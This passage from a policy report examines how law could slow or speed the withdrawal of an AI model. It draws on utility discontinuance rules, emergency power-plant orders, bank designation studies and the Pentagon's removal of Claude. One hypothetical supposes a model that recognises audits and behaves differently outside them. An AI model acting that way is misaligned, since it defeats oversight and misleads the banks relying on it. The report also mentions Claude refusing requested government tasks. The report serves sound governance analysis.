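| Share the ICC investigated | 45% | 30% |
| Average time to a decision | 197 days | 96 days |
| Average if investigated | 352 days | 184 days |
| Average if not investigated | 61 days | 56 days |
| Longest case | 1,043 days | 474 days |

The 1980 Act set deadlines for investigations and let the ICC decide whether to hold them, and the average wait fell by half. A regulator can therefore make withdrawal much easier without lowering its standard for approving it. The fastest decision after the reform still took 29 days, which would be slow for an emergency withdrawal.

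GAO found that the ICC refused closure for only 6.9% of the 36,900 miles of line it ruled on between 1970 and 1985. That figure may understate how strict the test was, because railways had less reason to apply when they expected to be refused. For those that did apply, the main burden was having to keep running trains at a loss while they waited for a decision. When lines closed, the businesses that lost service mostly switched to trucks, and the increases in shipping costs they reported averaged 19%.

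The procedure has since become simpler for little-used lines. According to the STB's *Abandonment*, most requests now concern track that has been unused for at least two years or has too little traffic to make a profit. A full application still normally takes up to 110 days.

Natural gas companies face a stricter rule. Section 7(b) of the Natural Gas Act of 1938 forbids a company from abandoning an interstate service until the federal energy regulator has held a hearing and given permission. The regulator must find either that the gas supply is too depleted to justify continuing the service or that public convenience or necessity permits the abandonment. The section sets no deadline and has no emergency exception.

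The duty to keep serving can outlast a contract. In *California v. Southland Royalty* (1978), a company had leased land in Texas for 50 years and sold gas from it across state lines. When the lease ended in 1975, the owners wanted to sell the remaining gas within Texas, where it could fetch a higher price. The Supreme Court held that the gas had to keep flowing to the interstate market until the regulator approved an end to that service. If a similar rule covered AI, a developer could not end its duty to serve by letting its contracts expire.

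### Power plants that had to stay open

State regulators and grid operators handle most decisions about closing American power plants. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act also lets the Secretary of Energy order a plant to run in an emergency. Since May 2025 the Trump administration has used this power to keep plants open past their planned closing dates.

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on 31 May 2025. Eight days earlier, the Department of Energy ordered it to stay available for 90 days, and has issued a new order each time the old one expired. The seventh order runs from 15 November 2026 to 12 February 2027, according to the department's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026).

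Michigan, two other states and several environmental groups sued. On 11 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled unanimously that the department had exceeded its authority. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the power "a narrow, last-resort backstop" (PBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). The department asked the full court to rehear the case and issued its seventh order before the court answered (Daly, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, 2026).

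The two sides also dispute whether the plant was needed. The department said that the plant supplied more than 650 megawatts every day during the severe winter storms of early 2026, and that its emergency orders had prevented blackouts. Environmental groups said there was no evidence that the plant had ever prevented an outage. Campbell could have supplied that much electricity without preventing an outage, if other plants could have supplied it instead.

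In May 2026 Inside Climate News reported that a lawyer for the owner, Consumers Energy, had put the net cost of keeping the plant open at $43 million. By November the company said it had spent more than $300 million, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). Only the first figure is net, so part of the difference is probably income from selling the electricity.

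The order for unit 1 of Colorado's Craig coal plant came on 30 December 2025, a day before the unit was due to retire. A broken valve had already shut the unit down, so the owners, Tri-State and Platte River, had to repair it to comply. They objected that the government was taking their property without proper compensation. The Department of Energy kept the order in place, and in April 2026 the owners asked a federal court to cancel it (Tri-State and Platte River, 2026).

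These orders apply only to electricity, but they show that an emergency power meant for short periods can delay a planned exit for more than a year. The Campbell ruling came almost 16 months after the first order, so a company subject to an unlawful order may have to keep serving for a long time before a court rules against the order.

### When continuing loses money

The US Constitution limits how far a state can force a company to serve at a loss. In *Brooks-Scanlon v. Railroad Commission* (1920), a Louisiana lumber company wanted to stop running a small railway that was losing money. The state's highest court thought the company could be made to continue if its lumber and railway businesses together made a profit. The US Supreme Court disagreed, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a carrier "cannot be compelled to carry on even a branch of business at a loss".

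Later decisions narrowed this protection. In 1925 the Court let Arkansas require a company to keep running an unprofitable streetcar line as long as the company kept the franchise for its other lines. A company may therefore have to accept some losses to keep its franchise, but it can usually escape them by giving up the whole regulated business.

The rule against forcing a company to serve at a loss would give little help to an AI developer whose model was dangerous but profitable. If the model screened payments for 200 banks and earned $50 million a year, the developer could not argue that it was serving at a loss. A developer with an unprofitable model might have a good claim, but it could still have to run the model while the courts decided the case.

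When a company becomes insolvent, the British government can use special administration, in which a court appoints an administrator to run the company in the public interest instead of just selling its assets to pay its debts. In November 2021, Bulb became the first energy supplier to enter this procedure. It had more than 1.5 million customers, and the regulator did not expect any rival to take them all on while gas prices were so high.

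The administrator had to keep supplying energy at the lowest reasonable cost until somebody could rescue the company or take over its customers. Octopus Energy took over the customers in December 2022. The government had provided about £3 billion by then, but in March 2023 the National Audit Office estimated that the final cost to the public would be £246 million, because Octopus was due to repay most of the money.

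A similar procedure could keep hospitals and banks from losing service overnight if an AI developer went bankrupt. But Bulb's product was safe to keep supplying. If a developer's model were misaligned, an administrator with the same instructions would be required to keep it running and might lack the staff to judge whether it was safe.

### Leaving and being told to stop

Discontinuance rules limit a company's freedom to stop providing a service, but they do not normally prevent a safety regulator from ordering a shutdown. A gas company may need months to get permission to abandon a pipeline that loses money. If the same pipeline becomes hazardous, the federal pipeline safety agency can order it shut down before holding a hearing if waiting would probably cause serious harm. The railway safety agency has a similar power over dangerous track.

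| US service | Time for approval to leave | What happens in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 31 days after public notice, or 60 for dominant carriers under the older rule | A carrier can ask afterwards if the cause was beyond its control |
| Freight railway | Normally up to 110 days for a full application | The safety agency can close the track at once, and the railway can suspend traffic itself |
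| Interstate gas | No deadline in the statute | The safety agency can close a hazardous pipeline at once |
| Power plant | Varies by state | The Energy Department can order the plant to stay open |

A railway's own power to suspend traffic for safety is the most useful comparison for AI. If a flood damages a bridge, for example, the railway can declare an embargo and stop its trains immediately, without applying to abandon the line. If the embargo lasts unreasonably long, the regulator can treat it as an unlawful abandonment.

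Authorities sometimes disagree about whether a service should continue. In August 2005 a study found that pollution from the Potomac River coal plant in Alexandria, Virginia, could exceed health limits nearby. The state's environmental regulator told the owner, Mirant, to protect residents, and Mirant shut the plant down within days. Washington's utility regulator asked the federal government to intervene because the plant helped supply power to central Washington. In December the Energy Department ordered Mirant to run the plant again, at least when nearby transmission lines were out of service.

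Mirant had a health reason to stop, backed by a state regulator's warning, but the federal government put the power supply first. Its order did not require the plant to run at full power all the time. An AI developer could face the same conflict if a safety agency wanted its model withdrawn and a bank regulator feared that this would disrupt payments.

### What binds AI developers now

No law requires an American AI developer to get approval before retiring a model. Section 214 applies to telecommunications carriers, and an AI service is not telecommunications merely because it reaches customers over a network. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that even broadband internet access falls outside the rules for common carriers, which must serve everyone on reasonable terms. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law to impose a similar duty on AI developers.

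Developers' main commitments are in contracts and published retirement policies. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. Amazon promised at least six months' notice for models on Bedrock, its service for renting access to AI models. These periods apply to routine retirements, and a customer would have trouble enforcing a published policy that its contract did not include.

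Contracts often give the provider a way to act faster. In its general cloud agreement, Amazon promised 12 months' notice before ending an important function, except for emergencies and legal requirements. Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend access if it reasonably believed there was a risk to its services. Such a clause might easily cover a misaligned model that was attacking the developer's systems, but less easily one that was giving a single bank bad advice.

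Large customers can negotiate stricter terms, and European banks must secure the transition period that DORA requires for important functions. The British rule requires designated suppliers to prepare for ending a service, but not to ask permission.

The usual remedy for breaking a contract is money. Suppose a bank pays a developer $2 million a year, and the developer switches off the model without the promised notice. The bank has to delay payments and loses $20 million as a result. Standard terms often cap damages at about a year's fees, so the bank might recover only $2 million. A court would rarely order the developer to turn the model back on, because judges generally prefer awarding damages to supervising a complicated service. Under a rule like section 214, a court could order the developer to keep providing the service.

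A developer can also retire a model without destroying it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, with rare exceptions. A developer that keeps the weights has less reason to hesitate before switching a model off, because it can restore the model if the fears that led to the shutdown prove mistaken.

### Proposals to regulate AI like a utility

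The case for utility regulation begins with the risk of monopoly. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), the legal scholar Tejas Narechania argues that some AI applications may tend towards a single supplier because they cost a lot to build, serving another customer costs little, and each customer can supply data that improves the product. Similar economics once led governments to regulate railways and telephone companies.

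In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman extend the argument. They find that a few companies dominate parts of the chain that runs from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. Their remedies include separating businesses that compete with their own customers, requiring companies to treat customers equally, and creating public alternatives. A cloud provider might, for example, have to offer rival developers the same access to computing power as its own AI team.

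None of those remedies requires approval before a model can be withdrawn. A developer that cuts off all its customers at the same moment has treated them equally. Separation could make withdrawal easier, because a cloud provider that did not own the model would lose less by removing it. A public alternative could give customers another service to use.

Utility status often brings a duty to serve, because customers with only one possible supplier need protection if that supplier withdraws. This is a good reason to impose the duty on the owner of the only power line into a town. It is a weaker reason to impose it on the provider of an AI model with several close competitors, though it would become stronger if banks built so much around one model that switching took a year.

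Requiring approval would also discourage false claims about safety. A developer might drop a cheap old model to make customers buy an expensive new one, and call this a precaution. A regulator that could ask for test results would be better able to detect this than a hospital with three weeks to find a replacement.

### Pulling a model overnight

Suppose Congress applies a rule like section 214 to widely used AI models and makes the FCC responsible for it. A Californian developer's model screens payments for 200 American banks. On Monday evening, the developer's own tests show that the model has learned to recognise audits and behaves differently outside them. No customer has complained, but the developer wants to switch the model off before midnight.

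The developer files an application that night. Under the 2026 rules, FCC staff have ten business days to publish a notice or ask for more information, so the notice could appear on day 14. Automatic approval would follow on day 45. If several banks objected that they had no other way to screen payments, the FCC could take the application off the fast track, and the developer might wait for months.

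The emergency rule would probably not help, because the servers work and the developer is choosing to switch them off. The developer could ask for special permission under the statute. An official would then have to decide within a few hours whether to believe technical evidence that the banks had never seen, knowing that approval could delay millions of payments the next morning.

If the developer switched the model off without waiting, a bank could ask a court to order the developer to turn it back on. The court could refuse, since courts consider the public interest before granting such orders, and evidence of deception would count heavily. But the developer would still have broken the law by switching the model off, whereas today it might only owe damages.

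The developer's one good option under the law would be to move all 200 banks to last year's version that evening. Section 214 lets a carrier replace equipment without approval if the change does not impair the adequacy or quality of its service. By analogy, the developer could switch versions if the old one screened payments about as well. This would work if the fault was new, but not if the whole model family shared it or if the old version missed twice as much fraud.

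A duty to serve could also change what developers do before an emergency. A company that knew it could not withdraw a model quickly might test it for longer before offering it to banks, or keep an older version ready. It might also avoid looking for faults, because it would have to disclose them in an application to withdraw the model and keep running the model in the meantime.

A safety order could release the developer from its duty, but no American agency has a general power to issue one. At present, the quickest way to withdraw a model from all 200 banks is for the developer to switch it off. A rule copied from section 214 would make the developer wait for a regulator's approval before doing so.

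## Does being named critical protect a provider?

Designation could make a provider harder to remove by publicly marking it as indispensable. A bank choosing a cloud service might prefer a company on the Treasury's list. Lenders might charge that company less interest, and officials might hesitate to act against a business they had publicly called critical. Designation doesn't, however, require a provider to get permission before it withdraws a model.

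Being named critical can protect a provider only if customers, investors and officials learn something new from the list and act on it. The best evidence comes from banking, where an American official first told Congress in 1984 that some banks were too important to fail.

### What happened to bank shares

In 1984, the US government rescued Continental Illinois, then the country's seventh-largest bank. Todd Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, defended the rescue before Congress that September. He said the government would not currently let any of the 11 largest banks fail, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the R Street Institute.

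O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, measured the response with an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return predicted from the wider market's movement. If a bank's shares normally move in line with the market but rise 3% on a day when the market rises 1%, the method attributes the extra two percentage points to the announcement. Shares in the banks considered too big to fail gained value, while shares in other banks lost value. The size of the effect depended on a bank's size and solvency.

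O'Hara and Shaw found that investors reacted to the newspaper's description of the policy, which differed from what the Comptroller had intended. A government that publishes a list of critical companies may likewise have little control over what investors think it has promised.

Conover offered protection without new duties, whereas modern designation comes with extra regulation. Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015), in *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking*, separated the effect of being named from the effect of the regulation. They studied the 300 largest banks from 52 countries across 12 announcements made while governments were developing stricter rules for global systemically important banks. The rules lowered the value of the banks that would have to follow them. Being named as one of those banks raised a bank's value, but this offset only part of the loss.

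The increase could have come from an expectation of rescue. To test this, SFI's *Is the New Regulation for Global Systemically Important Banks Effective* (2015) compared banks with different levels of government ownership. A state-owned bank can already expect help, so the label should be worth less to it, and the paper found that it was. The paper also checked whether the label was worth more to banks in countries whose governments have good credit ratings and can better afford a rescue, but the result was inconclusive.

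Three other studies found no clear reaction when the Financial Stability Board published its first full list of these banks on 4 November 2011, according to a review in *An Event Study Analysis of Too-Big-to-Fail After the Dodd-Frank Act* (Allen, Cyree and colleagues, 2018). One of the three did find that European banks' shares had risen earlier, when regulators announced how they would choose the banks. Investors had probably worked out most of the names from the method.

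The same review reports a much larger effect for insurers. Those that regulators later named as globally important gained 11.7% over eight events between 2008 and 2013. But the first event was the bailout of AIG, so the figure combines the effect of designation with the effect of news of an actual rescue.

Allen and colleagues also tested whether a government can take the protection away. They followed 55 American banks from 2010 to 2015, while the United States was ending emergency lending to individual firms. Shares in the largest banks barely reacted, though they should have fallen if investors had stopped expecting rescues. When lawmakers first narrowed the emergency lending power, shares fell at 11 banks, eight of them among the smallest in the sample. Removing a cloud provider from a list of critical companies might similarly do little to change what investors expect.

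Designating a large cloud provider probably gives investors little new information. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, wrote in *What customers need to know about implementing the UK regime* that it was preparing on the assumption that it would be designated. An AI developer's importance is harder for investors to see, because many banks reach its models through another company's cloud. If the Treasury named a developer whose model screened payments at 25 banks, investors might learn for the first time how much those banks relied on it.

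### Cheaper borrowing

If lenders expect a government to rescue a company, they accept a lower interest rate. CORE Econ's *Too big to fail*, part of a free economics teaching project, calculates the reduction by multiplying three numbers: the chance that the company gets into serious trouble, the chance that the government then rescues it, and the share of lenders' money that a rescue would save.

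Across 19 studies, 106 estimates of how much less systemically important banks pay to borrow range from almost nothing to 3.5 percentage points. At the top of that range, a bank with $10 billion of debt would save $350 million a year in interest. The average advantage peaked during the 2007–2009 financial crisis, when governments were rescuing banks.

In the consultation version of its evaluation, the Financial Stability Board (2020) examined whether later reforms had reduced the advantage. Based on the prices of credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a borrower's default, systemically important banks had a significantly smaller advantage in 2012–2019 than in 2009–2011. But their advantage over the whole period from 2009 to 2019 was not significantly smaller than before the crisis. Results based on bond prices were inconsistent. In the EU, for example, they showed no advantage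 even before the crisis.

One important reform was "resolution", a procedure that makes a failing bank's shareholders and some of its creditors bear the losses while its essential services continue. The funding advantage tended to be smaller in countries that had adopted more of these reforms. In its final report, the Financial Stability Board (2021) concluded that the reforms had reduced moral hazard, the temptation to take risks because someone else will pay for the losses. The Board had to rely on indirect evidence because few banks had gone through resolution.

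The Financial Stability Board cites Moenninghoff and colleagues among the studies suggesting that investors came to expect fewer bailouts. Moenninghoff and colleagues also found that the label itself had value. These findings can both be true if the new rules lowered investors' expectations of a bailout by more than the list raised them. Designation may therefore give a company little financial protection if investors believe the government has a workable plan for letting it fail.

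The EU's list of domestically important banks is some evidence that the effects of designation change over time. *Market reactions to the assessment of Other Systemically Important Institutions* reports that the cost of insuring these banks' debt rose at first but fell over a longer period. Investors may have noticed the cost of regulation first and the protection later. Other changes in the banks' finances could also explain the fall.

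### MetLife's fight against designation

Designation is not mainly a benefit, since companies will sue to escape it. In December 2014 the US Financial Stability Oversight Council designated the insurer MetLife as systemically important. This put MetLife under Federal Reserve supervision and exposed it to capital requirements that the Fed had not yet written. MetLife sued the following month to overturn the designation.

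In March 2016 a federal judge cancelled MetLife's designation. The Council had not assessed how likely the company was to get into financial trouble, although its own guidance required this, and it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. MetLife's shares rose about 5% that day, which suggests that investors thought the burden outweighed any protection. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018.

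Fisher Investments, an American asset manager, noted that another company, GE Capital, applied to leave the list in the same week. GE Capital had been selling most of its business, and the Council released it in June 2016. AIG followed in 2017 and Prudential Financial in 2018, which left no companies on that list. GE Capital's case also shows that designation can encourage a company to shrink until regulators no longer consider it critical.

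A cloud provider has much less reason to fight designation. The Bank of England's *Appendix 6* (2023) estimated that the proposed British rules would cost each designated company £660,000 to £930,000 initially and about £500,000 a year afterwards. The estimate relied partly on a survey with only 12 usable responses. If a cloud provider earned £1 billion a year from British finance, the annual cost would be 0.05% of that revenue. The regulators are deciding how to recover the cost of their oversight and are taking comments until January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

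MetLife's experience shows that companies resist designation when it may force them to hold much more capital. Neither DORA nor the UK regime imposes such a requirement on technology suppliers, so even a small commercial benefit could outweigh the cost of being designated.

### Rescuing a company that isn't a bank

Governments already have ways to support a bank, including deposit insurance and central bank loans. DORA and the UK regime offer designated suppliers no financial support. To expect a rescue, lenders to a cloud provider or an AI developer would have to believe that the government would improvise one, perhaps because hospitals and banks could not operate without the company.

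We can use CORE Econ's three numbers to estimate which companies would benefit most from that belief. In the hypothetical example below, designation raises the chance of a rescue by 30 percentage points, and a rescue would save half of the lenders' money.

| | Profitable cloud provider | Loss-making AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious financial trouble in a year | 0.1% | 5% |
| Reduction in interest rate | 0.015 percentage points | 0.75 percentage points |
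| Annual saving on $10 billion of debt | $1.5 million | $75 million |

The saving would be negligible for the cloud provider because its lenders already expect repayment. The AI developer would save 50 times as much because it is 50 times as likely to need help.

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance AI chips. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word had confused her point. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should be allowed to fail if it made mistakes it could not fix. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States.

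David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He reasoned that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, so if one failed, others would take its place.

None of these statements concerned designation, but designation could weaken Sacks's argument. If EU supervisors had formally found OpenAI hard to replace, its lenders could cite that finding when the company ran short of money.

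### Would customers follow the list?

British regulators use the term "halo effect" for the possibility that designation makes a supplier more attractive. The Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), published jointly with the other two regulators, summarises 62 responses to their consultation. Nine respondents worried that the proposed limits on advertising would not fully prevent designation from affecting competition, partly because financial firms would see designated companies as more resilient and move towards them.

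Five respondents feared the opposite, that extra costs would disadvantage designated companies. Seven asked whether suppliers might stop offering some services to avoid designation. UK Finance (2024), the banks' trade association, also warned that rules seen as too burdensome could reduce the supply of services. The regulators thought this unlikely, partly because many of the same suppliers were already preparing for similar rules abroad.

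The PRA rulebook limits how a designated company can use its status in marketing. The company may say that the Treasury has designated it and that regulators oversee its systemic services, and it may name those services, as long as the statement is fair, clear and not misleading. It must not suggest that regulators endorse it, or that designation gives customers any advantage over using an undesignated supplier. It must also take reasonable steps to stop anyone acting on its behalf from suggesting either. DORA has no comparable advertising rule.

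Despite these limits, a bank may still treat designation as a reason to choose a provider. Suppose the London bank is choosing between a designated cloud provider and a smaller rival with equally good technology. If the bank picks the rival and it later has an outage, the manager who chose it may have to explain why the bank did not use a company on the Treasury's list. The manager could therefore feel safer choosing the designated provider, even if doing so does not reduce the bank's risk.

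The Bank of England and its fellow regulators do not consider a designated company inherently more resilient than a competitor offering a similar service. Banks remain responsible for managing the risks of whichever supplier they choose and must be able to justify an important choice. The regulators write that designation alone is not enough justification. That requirement should discourage banks from choosing a supplier just because it is designated, if supervisors ask for the justification before something goes wrong.

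The regulators also argue that compliance costs may offset the halo effect. They estimate these costs at £500,000 a year, which the largest cloud providers could absorb without raising prices noticeably, so the argument is unconvincing for them. It is more convincing for a smaller specialist such as Form3.

Some banks may have good reason to prefer a designated supplier, because the PRA rules require it to give customers of its systemic services its resilience test results and a version of its annual self-assessment. A smaller competitor might refuse to share as much. But this information covers whether the service can keep running, so a bank would learn little from it about whether an AI model was misaligned.

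Banking offers little evidence that customers move to designated companies. CORE Econ reports that the market share of systemically important banks has tended to decline since the reforms, as smaller banks and other lenders have taken some of their business. But the comparison may be too reassuring, because those banks had to raise more capital, which can make lending less attractive, whereas designation does not constrain a cloud provider's growth in a similar way.

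### How the companies have reacted

The large cloud providers have publicly accepted designation. After the EU list appeared, AWS called its designation a key milestone and said it expected oversight to promote a better understanding of how cloud technology makes finance more resilient. Manfra and Brady (2025) wrote in *A new era*, for Google Cloud, that customers would benefit from the oversight but that it did not replace their own responsibilities under DORA.

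In Google's similar British announcement, *Contributing to U.K. financial sector resilience as a critical third party*, Manfra and Brady (2026) acknowledged the Treasury's decision about the "systemic impact" of Google's services and predicted benefits for the whole financial sector. They did not claim that Google's customers were safer than a smaller provider's; that claim would have been a problem under the advertising rule.

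Wraight reports that the five companies the Treasury designated in November 2026 also made supportive or cooperative statements. Bloomberg's European director, Constantin Cotzias, added that a coherent global approach would be important. Companies that regulators are about to inspect have good reason to be polite, so these statements do not show whether the companies expect designation to help or hurt their business.

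Share prices are also hard to interpret. Amazon's shares fell about 4% and Microsoft's nearly 3% on 18 November 2025, the day the EU published its list. But the brokerage Rothschild & Co Redburn downgraded both companies that day because of doubts about the returns on AI spending. European finance is a small part of either company's business, so designation could affect their European customers without visibly moving the share price.

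Changes in banks' contracts would be better evidence. Researchers could use the EU's registers to see whether banks moved important work to the 19 listed companies faster after November 2025 than before. They would have to allow for price changes and new AI products, which could also attract banks to these companies.

For AI developers, the main evidence so far is that parts of the industry want designation. In the United States, industry groups have campaigned for AI to become a critical infrastructure sector, and AI companies have expressed interest in joining the EU's oversight framework voluntarily. A company that volunteers presumably expects to gain more than it loses. The gain might be protection, prestige, or the convenience of answering questions from one Lead Overseer instead of similar questions from hundreds of banks.

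### Would officials hold back?

A government that rescues a bank does not necessarily protect its owners or managers. When Continental Illinois failed, the government protected the creditors, but the R Street Institute points out that the bank's shareholders lost everything and its top managers lost their jobs.

Later rescues suggest that formal designation matters less than the damage officials fear. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the Financial Stability Board's list when it failed in March 2023, but the American government protected all its depositors. Credit Suisse was on the list and had a resolution plan, but the Swiss government instead arranged for UBS to buy it that month, with public support. Officials stepped in both times because they feared the trouble would spread. Two cases cannot rule out that designation has an effect, but they show that an unlisted company can also receive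 help.

The same would probably be true of AI. If 200 banks had no other way to screen payments, officials would hesitate to withdraw a faulty model whether or not its developer had been designated critical. Designation could add to their reluctance, since a regulator that had inspected the developer every year might have to admit that it missed the fault. But designation could also make the regulator act sooner, because the public would know whom to blame if the model kept causing harm.

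Resolution would not solve this problem, because its purpose is to keep services running, and with a misaligned AI model the service itself is the danger. A government could replace the developer's managers and wipe out its shareholders, but the same model would still be screening payments.

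## What past removals and sudden losses show

In 2026 the US military removed Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, from most of its classified systems. This is the closest real case to an emergency withdrawal. President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude immediately, but the military kept using it in a war, and more than six months later about a tenth of the work had still not moved off Claude.

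Governments have also removed Huawei equipment from telephone networks and Kaspersky software from American computers. Microsoft cut off an Indian oil refiner without warning, and three large outages showed how banks and public services cope with a sudden loss of service.

### The Pentagon and Claude

Claude was the first frontier model on classified US government networks and reached them through Palantir and Amazon, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and Anthropic refused the term on 26 February. The dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case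 Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

The Pentagon said it had no plans to use AI for either purpose but would not let a supplier set the limits. Anthropic could have lost a contract worth up to $200 million. Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

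On 27 February Trump ordered every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He also announced a six-month phase-out and threatened to punish Anthropic if it did not help, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day and told military contractors to stop doing business with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

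A supply-chain risk label is almost the opposite of designation as critical, because it marks a supplier as a danger to the customer. Yet the Pentagon also treated Claude as indispensable. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out in court that the department was banning contractors from using Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

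### How long it took

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, which set a deadline of 2 September.

The first organisations to move away from Claude were those that depended little on it or had most to lose by keeping it. Within days, ten defence start-ups backed by one investment firm had stopped using it for defence work and were looking for a replacement, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, the military's system for analysing battlefield data (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

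Units already using Claude in combat took much longer. American forces were relying on it in operations in Iran. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving them to something else. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the department was working to install several other models. In June the department was still testing products from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

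Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. An intelligence analyst who has spent a year learning which questions Claude answers badly has to learn that again with ChatGPT.

The Air Force's research laboratory told its contractors to remove every Anthropic product by 1 September, ahead of the Pentagon's own deadline, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). The Pentagon as a whole missed its deadline. On 10 September, 188 days after the removal order, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, adds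 that the Maven work had moved months earlier. Michael's 90% was a spoken estimate that could refer to systems, users or tasks.

Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute. He claimed that soldiers preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found that xAI's Grok was faster. He had an incentive to describe the change as a success, but if he was right, the military could have tested those models before February and stopped using Claude much sooner.

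The total cost is hard to calculate. Anthropic told the court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The military's own costs were probably mostly staff time for testing and retraining, which budgets seldom list separately.

### What the courts decided

The lawsuits did little to slow the removal because they concerned the label, not the Pentagon's right to change suppliers. Two courts were reviewing what looked like one decision because Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026).

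In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one of the labels on 26 March. She wrote that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find another supplier (Good Morning America (2026)). She objected that the government had gone further and apparently tried to punish the company. Her order did not require the military to keep Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers (Fortune (2026)). In late August she ruled for Anthropic again, finding the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

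The other label stayed in force throughout. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it in April, and Michael confirmed on 3 September that it still applied, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports. The court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

The appeals court majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). It reached this conclusion because Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and because the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation already under way. The majority rejected the claim that the Pentagon was punishing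 Anthropic for supporting AI regulation.

By that account, Claude was refusing tasks because its developer wanted it to. The Pentagon therefore had a dispute with Anthropic about who should control the model, but no evidence that the model was deceiving them both.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the security rationale was a pretext and that the ruling would threaten every defence contractor. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. At the start of December, one label had been struck down and the other upheld. The military would not have to resume using Claude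 even if Anthropic won completely.

### Huawei equipment in Britain and the United States

Britain's removal of Huawei from its 5G networks has a much longer timetable. In July 2020 the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had. American sanctions had cut Huawei off from chips it relied on, and Britain's cyber security agency no longer believed it could manage the risk of the substitutes.

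Operators had lobbied for a long deadline. BT's technology chief, Howard Watson, told MPs that removing all Huawei equipment within three years would cause blackouts for mobile customers nationwide. BT had an interest in emphasising the danger because it would have had to pay for a faster removal, but the engineering problem was real, since crews have to visit thousands of masts and a mast usually stops working while they replace its equipment. The government estimated that its restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

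UK ministers had no specific legal power to order Huawei's removal until Parliament passed a law in November 2021. They used that power in October 2022. By then they had postponed the deadline for removing Huawei from the most sensitive central part of the networks from January to December 2023, partly because of the pandemic and supply shortages. BT missed the later deadline for a small share of its traffic.

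In the United States, the main obstacle to removal was money. Many small rural carriers had bought Huawei equipment because it was cheap, and in 2020 Congress told them to replace it at public expense. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC later put the approved costs at $4.98 billion and could pay carriers only about 40% of their claims. Carriers were supposed to finish within a year of their first payment, but many could not afford to, and the FCC granted extensions. Congress did not provide the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024.

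Britain and the United States both count telecommunications as critical infrastructure. In Britain, the importance of the networks was a reason both to remove Huawei equipment and to do so slowly. In the United States, critical-sector status brought no funding for new equipment, and the carriers waited more than four years for Congress to provide it.

### Kaspersky and the automatic replacement

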